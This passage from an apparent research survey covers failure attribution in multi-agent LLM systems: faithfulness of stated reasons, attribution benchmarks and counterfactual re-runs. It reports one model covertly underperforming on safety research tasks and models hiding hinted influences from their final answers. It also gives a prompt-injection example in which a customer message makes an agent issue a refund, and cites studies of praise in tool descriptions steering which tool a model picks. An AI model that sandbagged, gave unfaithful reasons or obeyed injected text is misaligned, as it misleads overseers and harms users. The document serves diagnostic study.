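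None of the four kinds of information detectably changed the average quality of the work. One likely reason is that handoffs were rare, with at most 0.41 per task on GAIA and almost none on τ-bench. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise scores by 15 to 31 percentage points, an optimistic bound that assumes the best-suited peer takes over the whole task and does as well as it did before. Since average quality did not detectably change, a good outcome is poor evidence that the task went to the right agent.

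Some models also favoured models made by the same company. GPT-5.5 had one other OpenAI model among its ten peers, which would have received 10% of its handoffs if it had chosen at random. The actual share was 36.5%, though this is based on only 52 handoffs. The preference may have been justified, but if an orchestrator wrote "I chose this peer for its reasoning", we could not tell whether the peer's name had influenced the choice.

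### How to test a stated reason

Suppose O is a language model and writes that it chose E because E is faster. If this is true, O should choose E less often when E loses its speed advantage, and irrelevant changes should make little difference. Anyone who has O's original input can check, using on a small scale the method of re-running a system to test causes:

1. Repeat the choice many times with nothing changed, to find out how often O picks E.
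2. List F before E.
3. Replace the agents' names with random codes.
4. Reword the descriptions without changing any facts.
5. Make the response times equal, then make F the faster one.
6. Change the cost and the past error rates, first separately and then together.

If O picks E in 90 of 100 unchanged repeats, in 88 when the speeds are equal, and in 30 when F is listed first, then E's place in the list mattered far more than speed, the stated reason. With 100 repeats, chance alone can easily move a share near 50% by 10 points either way, so the drop to 88 could be due to chance, but the drop to 30 is too large for that.

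This example is plausible. Models also choose tools by reading descriptions, and experiments on those choices show large effects of this kind. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave models pairs of tool descriptions that differed in one respect and tested every pair in both orders. Adding empty praise such as "world-class" made two small OpenAI models choose a tool about 43 percentage points more often. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool's share of choices was 72 points higher than the second's. In a separate exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position, so an investigator cannot assume that being first helps.

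Praise also led to wrong choices. The smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, picked a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. When the praised tool was the unsuitable one, replacing the prose with plain data fields raised the model's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. Wang did not test whether the models mentioned the praise or the order in their reasoning.

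*Toolflation* (2026) uses a stricter design. Every tool has a random code name and the same price, and the order of the tools changes with each question, so only their descriptions can influence the choice.

The nearest evidence on how cost and past record affect the choice of agent comes from shopping. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that ratings, prices, order and persuasive messages shifted agents' choices, sometimes by 90 points or more, compared with 4 to 10 points for people. The agents reacted much more strongly to price when the products had equal ratings. A difference in past record could therefore hide the influence of cost in a test that changes only cost, so the last step of the procedure also changes both together.

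Results for one choice may not carry over to another. In *BiasBusters* (2025), the best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description resembled the request. But the same tampering with descriptions could reverse a preference in one case and barely affect it in another.

A reason can also pass every test and still be bad. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) points out that nothing ties a tool's description to what the tool does. If someone described E as "highly accurate", O may really choose E for its accuracy even though E is inaccurate.

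O's answer to the question of what would have changed its decision also needs testing. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models' answers to such questions tend to be either trivial or misleading. A trivial answer would be "I would have chosen F if E had been offline", which is true but useless.

### Is a stated reason evidence of the real one?

Testing takes time, and an investigator often has only the stated reason. The argument for relying on it is that a reason appears in a model's explanation more often when it influenced the choice than when it did not. If so, the explanation raises the probability that the reason is real.

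How far it does so depends on the size of the difference. Suppose speed decides half of O's choices, and O mentions speed in 90% of those and in 60% of the others. When O mentions speed, the probability that speed was decisive is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The statement has moved us only from 50% to 60%. If O mentioned speed every time, it would not move us at all.

The best support for the argument comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain each answer. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

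(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations reduce errors by 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations contain some self-knowledge and are more than plausible guesses.

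But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though that principle implies going straight on in both cases.

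Other researchers plant a known influence and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The figure was only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given that answer before.

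These rates depend heavily on the method. Two ways of judging the reasoning in the same cases gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Chen and colleagues, using less explicit hints, had found 39% in 2025.

Another of Young's results matters more for handoffs. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, an investigator who has only O's final message may be missing more informative text in its reasoning. A model's failure to mention a problem is also weak evidence that there was none. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models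 had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

Better models may narrow the gap. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier studies show that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but still far from perfect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that training can improve one measure of faithfulness without improving the rest.

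Stated reasons are therefore informative on average, but an investigator usually wants to explain a single handoff, and misleading reasons look the same as accurate ones. O's claim about speed is still a good reason to test speed first. The experiments used medical predictions, moral dilemmas and exam questions, so the figures may differ for handoffs.

### What a handoff record should contain

An ordinary trace leaves out information that both the contrast with F and the tests require. DecisionBench's delegation tool takes three inputs: the name of the peer, the text of the subtask and a budget. Zhou and Chan want high-stakes systems to keep auditable records of routing choices and the events that triggered them. A useful record of O's handoff to E would contain more information than either of these.

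| Field | Entry for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Candidates | E and F, in the order in which O saw them |
| Information available | Descriptions, response times, costs and past error rates as they stood at that moment, and anything O looked up |
| Instruction sent | The full text that E received, with the scan and any limit on time or money |
| Expected result | One amount, equal to the total on the purchase order |
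| Reason given | O's own words, and whether O wrote them before or after choosing |

The information must be copied when the choice is made, because averages and descriptions change. The copy should include the weights for a scoring rule, or the exact version and settings for a language model, or nobody can repeat the choice. Assigning a task does not grant authority, so the permission under which E acts needs a separate entry.

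The instruction matters because it may be all that E saw. If O wrote "read the largest number on the page", O may be at fault. The expected result is useful only if O records it before E replies, so that a program can check E's reading against the purchase-order rule described earlier.

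## Finding the decisive step by reading the record

After a wrong payment, the company will want to know which step to fix. People usually do failure attribution by reading the trace afterwards, and researchers have tested how well language models do this. The results depend heavily on the rule for choosing the decisive step, the one held responsible for the failure.

### Two rules, two culprits

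Most later work uses a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps adjust. Call the resulting run τ′. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

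A run can contain several decisive errors, and the decisive step is the earliest of them. This is the earliest-error rule.

In the invoice run, P would have paid 1,200 if E had read 1,200 or if C had caught the misreading. Both mistakes are decisive errors, and the decisive step is E's because it came first.

The rule applies only to mistakes, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts as one. O could have sent the invoice to F, which would probably have read it correctly. But O's scoring rule favoured E, and a choice that follows a reasonable rule is not obviously a mistake. If an investigator counts that choice as a mistake, the decisive step may move to O.

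Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule. For them, the decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails.

Under this recovery rule, C's approval is the decisive step in the invoice run. A correct payment was still 80% likely after E's misreading, because C catches 80% of misreadings, but it became impossible once C approved, because P pays whatever C approves.

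Taken literally, "every feasible continuation" is too strict a condition for language models, because their outputs vary. If P questioned one payment in a million, failure would not be inevitable until P had paid, so the decisive step would be P's. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering the agents' roles. They count an error as recoverable while a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching it, and they assign responsibility to that agent if it misses the error.

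Now suppose O told C to check only the figure's format, for example that it is a number in the right currency. C does its job when it approves 12,000. Which agent made the decisive error depends on when O gave this instruction.

If O gave the narrow instruction after E's reading, the earliest error is still E's. But under the recovery rule the decisive step is O's, because O could still have ordered a full check and its instruction prevented one.

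If O gave the instruction at the start, before E had read anything, the two answers swap. The earliest error is O's instruction, assuming that it counts as a mistake and that a full check would have caught the misreading. Failure became inevitable only when E misread the figure, since no agent had the job of checking it. Until then, failure was avoidable because E reads 90% of invoices correctly.

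| Case | Earliest-error rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|
| C had to check the amount | E | C |
| After E's reading, O told C to check only the format | E | O |
| Before E's reading, O told C to check only the format | O | E |

The facts of each case are undisputed, but one rule directs attention to the source of the error and the other to the last missed chance to stop it.

The company can't determine from either rule which repair is best. Halving E's error rate would reduce wrong payments from 2% to 1%, and so would halving the share of misreadings that C misses. Either repair might be the cheaper one.

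### Who&When: the first test of automatic attribution

Zhang and colleagues applied the earliest-error rule to build Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and these account for 126 of the failures. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The tasks were realistic questions that needed web searches and other tools.

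Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took them about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those cases until they agreed.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step, and showed it the log in three ways:

1. All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
2. Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
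3. Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over the two kinds of system and tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. The best results, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, came from different methods. The best method for the step beat random guessing by less than three percentage points.

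A model that reads the whole log at once has more evidence about which agent was at fault, but it has trouble finding a single step in a long text. A model that reads step by step can focus on each action, but it may stop before reaching the important evidence. On the hand-built team, combining the two methods raised step accuracy to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for reading the log all at once. On the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to 0%.

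Such weak results can still be useful. Given the whole record at once, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled step in 43% of the hand-built team's failures, which could save a developer some reading. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible for those failures. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

The labels may be unreliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model re-read 88 of the runs and find the step where the error entered. In 37 of them, this step came before the labelled decisive step. The difference does not prove the labels wrong, because an early slip may lead to a failure without being the mistake an expert would correct. The finding also depends on one model's reading of each run.

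The same researchers found a more serious problem with a simple text search. In 26 of the hand-built team's 58 failures, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Most of the labels for these runs name an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made a mistake, but correcting it might not have prevented the crash. A label that must name an agent cannot represent this kind of failure.

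### TraceElephant: what the agents had in front of them

C outputs "Approved: 12,000" in all three versions of the invoice run. Only C's input shows whether O asked it to check the amount or just the format. The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full prompts they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

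TraceElephant adds the missing material. It contains traces of 220 failures from three systems. Two are teams of the kinds found in Who&When, and the third is SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Each trace includes every agent's input and output, the results of tool calls, and metadata such as the agents' settings and the system's design. TraceElephant also provides the software needed to run the systems again.

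Experts used the recovery rule to label the failures. Before they discussed difficult cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

The best method that only read the traces used an agent that could look up parts of the record as it worked. Given the correct answer to the task, it identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the answer, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. The researchers then removed information from the traces while still providing the answer.

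| Record | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing the metadata did, and accuracy fell more for finding the step than for finding the agent. This is good evidence for keeping the full instruction in a handoff record. It also indicates how much accuracy is lost when privacy settings leave messages out of traces by default.

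In another condition, the method proposed likely steps, re-ran the system from those points, and used the results to check its guesses. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%, and step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The method found the correct step in 73 failures instead of 67, a difference that could be partly due to chance. The re-runs mostly tested one changed step at a time, so the result provides little evidence about the more thorough methods that estimate causes or shared responsibility from many re-runs.

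Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the method located 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until later work fails, while a late mistake tends to leave visible evidence nearby. This is a problem because most of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's runs came early.

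### Does every failure have one decisive step?

Who&When and TraceElephant both assign exactly one decisive step to each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several equally reasonable candidates for that step, because analysts have different ideas of how the run should have gone. In its example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so they choose different decisive steps.

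To measure this, the paper introduced MP-Bench, a collection of 289 failed runs from 121 systems. Three experts read every run independently. They marked each step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%.

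MP-Bench therefore doesn't ask a model for one correct step. The model reads each log three times, and a program ranks the steps by how often the model marked them. It then compares this ranking with the experts' ranking, using a measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its simplest form, a ranking earns

g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

where g₁ is the value of the step in first place, g₂ that of the step in second place, and so on. Dividing by the score of the best possible ranking gives a number between 0 and 1.

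Suppose three experts mark C's step in the invoice run, two mark E's and one marks O's, and each mark is worth one point. The best ranking is C, E, O, which earns 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. A model that answers E, C, O earns 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39, for an nDCG of 0.92. If the model had to name the one decisive step and the label was C, its answer of E would score zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest model overall. It scored 0.44 for hand-built systems and 0.79 for generated ones on a version of nDCG that gives extra weight to steps experts agree on. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The paper concludes that earlier tests made models look bad at attribution by wrongly assuming a single correct answer.

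This conclusion goes too far, because MP-Bench changed the labels and the scoring at the same time. A model can do well on it without being able to identify the step that Who&When requires. An nDCG of 0.44 also leaves a lot of room for improvement, even if it is well above chance.

The experts' disagreement also comes partly from the instructions, which gave no rule for choosing among several errors. One expert could mark E, another C and a third both, even though all three agreed about what happened to the invoice. If only one expert marked a step, that expert might have viewed the task differently, or the other two might have overlooked the step.

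People who follow one rule can agree much more closely. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators look for the earliest mistake that was responsible for a failure and that no later step repaired. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 on 86 longer software runs. Teams working on open-ended questions may be harder to judge. Close agreement also shows only that people can apply a rule consistently, since experts trained on the earliest-error rule could all name E while those trained on the recovery rule could all name C.

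Later results on Who&When give another reason to doubt that arbitrary labels fully explain the low scores. Newer methods identify the exact step close to 50% of the time, compared with 14.2% for GPT-4o. Such a large improvement would be hard to explain if the labels were mostly arbitrary, although some of it may come from regularities in where the labels fall.

MP-Bench therefore mostly changes the task. The new task may be better for a developer, who can work down a ranked list, starting with the steps that everyone considers faulty. It is less suitable for a company that has to decide which of two suppliers should pay for a failure. MP-Bench also suggests that combining different models can improve scores. Combinations of three models, each run once, scored up to 0.50 on hand-built systems, compared with 0.44 for the best single model run three times.

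### Following an error backward through the trace

Several methods from late 2026 start at the visible failure and work backward. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call theirs EMFA. On the invoice run it would work like this:

1. A model works out from the original instruction what success requires, then finds the step where the failure becomes visible. This is P's payment of 12,000.
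2. The model divides the run into subtasks and draws arrows from steps that produce information to steps that use it. The arrows lead from E to C and from C to P.
3. Starting at P, the method follows the arrows backward and collects C's and E's steps. A model then reads the collected steps in their original order and marks where the error enters, passes on, changes or gets corrected. The error enters at E, and C passes it on.
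4. The method selects at most two candidates from this path. It adds at most two more from any loops in which agents kept repeating themselves without progress.
5. For each candidate, a model judges whether a small repair at that step would have prevented the failure.

EMFA would probably name E, the correct answer under the earliest-error rule. The last stage is only a model's estimate of what would have happened, since EMFA does not rerun the system.

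With GPT-4o, EMFA found the correct step in 32.8% of the hand-built team's failures in Who&When and 50.0% of the generated teams' failures. Removing the candidates from the backward path cut step accuracy on the hand-built team to 1.7%, while removing the candidates from loops only cut it to 31.0%. Three open-weight models all did worse than GPT-4o even though they were newer, possibly because the researchers adapted their prompts to GPT-4o.

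*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses simple program rules instead of a model to find the links. It connects a step to the earlier handoff that assigned the work. It also connects steps that contain the same distinctive number, identifier or quotation, ignoring items that appear in more than about a quarter of the records. In a long log covering many invoices, the figure 12,000 would connect P's payment with C's approval and E's reading. The parent identifiers in an ordinary trace leave out these connections.

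CoLFA keeps all steps by the agent that produced the final result. It also keeps the steps by the agent just before it that led to the handed-over content, and the steps by other agents that directly supplied something. It replaces repeated passages with references to their first appearance and adds a short overview of the whole run. A model then reads this material once and names one step as decisive.

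On Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the correct agent in 65.8% of cases and the correct step in 28.3% when it read each log all at once. With CoLFA, it found the agent in 69.6% and the step in 46.2%. The best competing method found the correct step in 44.0% of cases, or 81 of the 184 failures, compared with 85 for CoLFA. CoLFA has a clearer advantage in token use, with about 10,700 tokens per failure compared with 53,500 for the competing method.

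CoLFA did much worse on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps each. It found the exact step in 21.8% of cases with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 23.6% with GLM-5.3-Flash, and about a third of its answers were within five steps of the labelled step. CoLFA can only choose a step that its rules have selected, so it fails whenever agents pass on an error without leaving a recognisable link. For example, the link might be lost if a model paraphrased 12,000 as "the amount on the scan".

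Other methods also reduce what the final judge has to consider. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what steps look like in successful runs, then gives a model only the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, along with their immediate neighbours. This raised GPT-5's step accuracy from 16.3% to 29.9%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the log into a model, records the model's internal activity at each step, and trains a small network to recognise the activity that goes with decisive steps, rather than asking a model for a verdict.

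The table shows how often these methods found the exact step in Who&When. CORRECT, in the last row, gives patterns from earlier failures to the judge.

| Method | Model | Generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| Step by step | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| All at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
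| EMFA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | Qwen3.5-plus | 58.7% | 31.0% |

The conditions vary between rows. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the correct answers to the original questions, and EMFA did not. Even so, the table shows that newer models alone have not solved the problem, and that preparing the log better helps a good deal. On the hand-built team, no method in the table finds the decisive step in more than about a third of the failures (19 of 58). The crashes in 26 of those runs may be part of the reason.

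The gains from shorter inputs are compatible with TraceElephant, where fuller records helped. Seeing the information an agent had when it acted helps a judge, but having to read a hundred unrelated steps makes its task harder. The best approach is probably to record everything and select from it later.

Differences between rules also affect the scores. Jin and colleagues define their target as the earliest decisive error, but they also test ReCast on TraceElephant, whose labels follow the recovery rule. ReCast found the labelled step in 35.7% of TraceElephant's failures from generated teams and 27.0% of those from Magentic-One. If the invoice run were in TraceElephant, a method that named E would be right by Jin and colleagues' definition but wrong by the label.

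### High scores on planted errors

Labelling real failures is slow, so some researchers plant an error in a run and ask a model to find it. This gives them thousands of examples with a known answer, but models score much higher on these than on real failures. On Who&When Pro, a collection of planted errors, ReCast found the faulty step in 91.4% of cases after training on other examples from the collection. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, scored 63.6% without such training, about twice its score on the generated teams' real failures.

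This is partly because planting an error can leave traces of its own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) looked for shortcuts that find the labelled step without understanding the run. In one part of Who&When Pro, planting the errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a program that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

A method can also score fairly well by always guessing an early step, if most of the labeled decisive steps in a collection come near the beginning. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports scores as gains over a guess based on position alone. The same adjustment would make other results easier to interpret. In Who&When, for example, always choosing the first step is correct for 16.1% of the generated teams' failures but only 1.7% of the hand-built team's.

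There is also little evidence that finding the labelled step helps anyone repair a system. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct the steps CoLFA identified and rerun the tasks.

### Helping people find the fault

Designers, analysts and other specialists increasingly set up multi-agent systems and, like developers, have to work out why a run failed. They may know better than a developer whether the result is any good. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at a large company who worked with such systems. Ten were developers, researchers or engineering managers, and two were specialists in other fields with little AI expertise. The interviewees complained that existing tools were hard to learn and that they couldn't stop a run halfway to fix a problem. They wanted to see clearly which agent did what and to be able to tell which one had caused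 a failure.

In response, the researchers built XAgen, a tool that turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. The parts of the flowchart light up in order as the run proceeds. Users can comment on any result and change an agent's instructions. A language model also scores each task's result against its goal, taking the users' comments into account, and explains the score.

Eight employees with varying experience in AI development tried XAgen on two faulty systems, one that designed a web page and one that wrote part of an academic paper. They also used raw logs together with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring tool.

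Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, and several said the model's scores helped them find the agent responsible. The comment feature got the lowest ratings, perhaps because the 20-minute sessions left little time to revise a system repeatedly.

The study was small and measured only participants' opinions, not whether they found the right agent or how quickly. It also did not report separate results for people without a technical background. Accuracy matters because a convincing explanation can be wrong, and some participants copied the model's explanations straight into the agents' instructions. One called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own".

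Scoring each task against its own goal can also miss errors. It could catch E's misreading if the model compared the figure with the invoice. But in the imaginary power-grid case from Reid and colleagues, both the report that the substation was "stable" and the announcement based on it might pass, because the error was that one agent misunderstood what the other meant by "stable". The flowchart would at least show a user that the announcement depended on the report.

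## Testing causes by running the system again

An investigator who only reads the trace can at best estimate whether P would have paid 1,200 if E had read the invoice correctly. They can test that estimate with a counterfactual re-run, which involves restoring the system to the moment before a chosen step, changing or resampling that step, and letting the agents continue. Re-runs helped only a little in the TraceElephant experiments, but other researchers have based entire methods on them.

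### A run as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from earlier variables and chance. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes agent runs in this form. At step k, an agent sees a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all messages so far. Its language model draws an action from a probability distribution,

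aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ),

and a tool returns a result, which becomes part of the next state. When the run ends, a scoring function turns it into an outcome. For the invoice system, let the outcome be 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a right one.

An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the others in place. The agents then make fresh decisions at every later step. Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay (CAR), offers five interventions.

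| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action | E reads the same scan again |
| Force an action | C rejects the reading |
| Replace a tool's result | The scanner returns a sharper image |
| Edit the history | O's message to C now mentions the purchase order |
| Swap the model | A different model takes over from C's step onward |

Models give different answers to the same input, so a single re-run is weak evidence. CAR repeats each intervention many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

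### Redrawing one step

In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves when the agent calls the tool, but fixing that call would miss the problem because the agent has already decided to issue the refund.

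To test a step, CAR keeps all earlier actions as they were, samples the step again from the same model and continues the run without any corrections. This is meant to show how often the system would have avoided the failure if it had decided again from that point. In the invoice run, the results would be as follows.

| Re-run starts at | Errors that remain in place | Wrong payments | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
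| O's choice of E | None | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| E's reading | None | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.98 |
| C's check | E's misreading | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| P's payment | E's misreading and C's approval | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows why an early step can look like the cause of an error. O's scoring rule picks E every time, so redrawing O's choice never changes it. Wrong payments still fall from 1 to 0.02, because E and C also decide again. If O had begun the run by writing a greeting, redrawing the greeting would have the same apparent effect, so the size of the effect is not enough to identify the cause.

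Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which identifies the cause as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. In the invoice run, that step is C's check, because a new decision by C often saves the payment and a new decision by P never does. The recovery rule from the previous section also picks C, but it requires every continuation to fail, while Shah's rule requires only that the re-runs show no clear chance of rescue.

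Whether an effect counts as clear depends on the number of re-runs. Suppose P questioned one payment in a hundred. With 20 re-runs per step, the interval for P would almost certainly include zero, and the rule would pick C. With 10,000 re-runs of the same system, the interval would exclude zero and the rule would pick P. Investigators could avoid this by requiring a minimum effect size, but they would have to choose that minimum.

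### Putting in a corrected step

An investigator can also replace an agent's action with the right one instead of redrawing it. This substitution tests whether a right action at that point would have been enough to prevent the failure, whereas a redraw measures how often the agent would have avoided the failure by itself. Writing 1,200 into any one of E's reading, C's verdict or P's payment would repair the invoice run, so a successful repair does not show which agent was at fault.

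Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, apply substitution to teams with an orchestrator:

1. A language model splits the failed run into "trials". Each trial begins with a new plan and ends when the orchestrator plans again.
2. For each trial, the model names a step that it suspects and explains why.
3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan or one of the orchestrator's messages to a worker.
4. The software restores the state before that step, inserts the change and runs the system three times.

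Splitting the run matters because a team of agents may try several strategies, each with its own fatal mistake. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run.

They count a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. If fewer succeed, but the agents carried out the change in at least two, the suspicion is partly validated if those re-runs came more than 20% closer to a solution, and refuted otherwise. All other cases are inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the new instruction.

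| Tasks | Trials | Re-runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench part | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA part | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

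In one case, the re-runs refuted the model's suspicion about why the system had failed to answer a question about a train timetable. The model blamed the web-browsing agent for not finding a data file, and the new instruction told the agent to open it. The agent had already opened that file in the original run, and the re-runs failed again. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen. When the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three formerly inconclusive cases became solvable. Inconclusive results can therefore show what an agent cannot do, even though they don't test the original suspicion.

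*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps of a single agent. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the step gets a causal responsibility score of 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. The researchers compared CausalFlow with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it.

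| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired by CausalFlow | Repaired by Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 330 | 52.4% | 2.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 335 | 44.5% | 3.8% |

Each method started from its own failed runs, and the counts in the second column are CausalFlow's. In total, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

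Only the MBPP results come from running the corrected version. For the other tasks, a language model predicted whether the correction would have led to the right answer, so 354 of the 555 repairs are predictions. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the right answer, though it was told not to copy it. Hiding the answer lowered the success rate of individual corrections by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and by 6 on MedBrowseComp, but did not lower it on the other two benchmarks.

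CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as a series of labelled steps. On GSM8K, this format reduced accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0% before any repair, and the repairs only restored it to 88.1%.

In *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), Feng, Miao and colleagues corrected false claims in 141 failed attempts at questions about proteins. They kept everything before the corrected step unchanged and ran the rest again. This repaired 65 of the failures (46.1%). Corrections worked in 33 of 68 cases where the agent had found the right evidence but connected it wrongly to the answer, but in only 13 of 36 cases where it had a fact wrong.

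### Separating repair from luck

A corrected run may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. If the agents would succeed in 20% of unedited re-runs, three useless corrections to a step have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of producing at least one success, which would give that step a causal responsibility score of 1. Chance successes are even more likely with Feng and colleagues' method, because it keeps trying different sets of claims until one works or the budget runs out.

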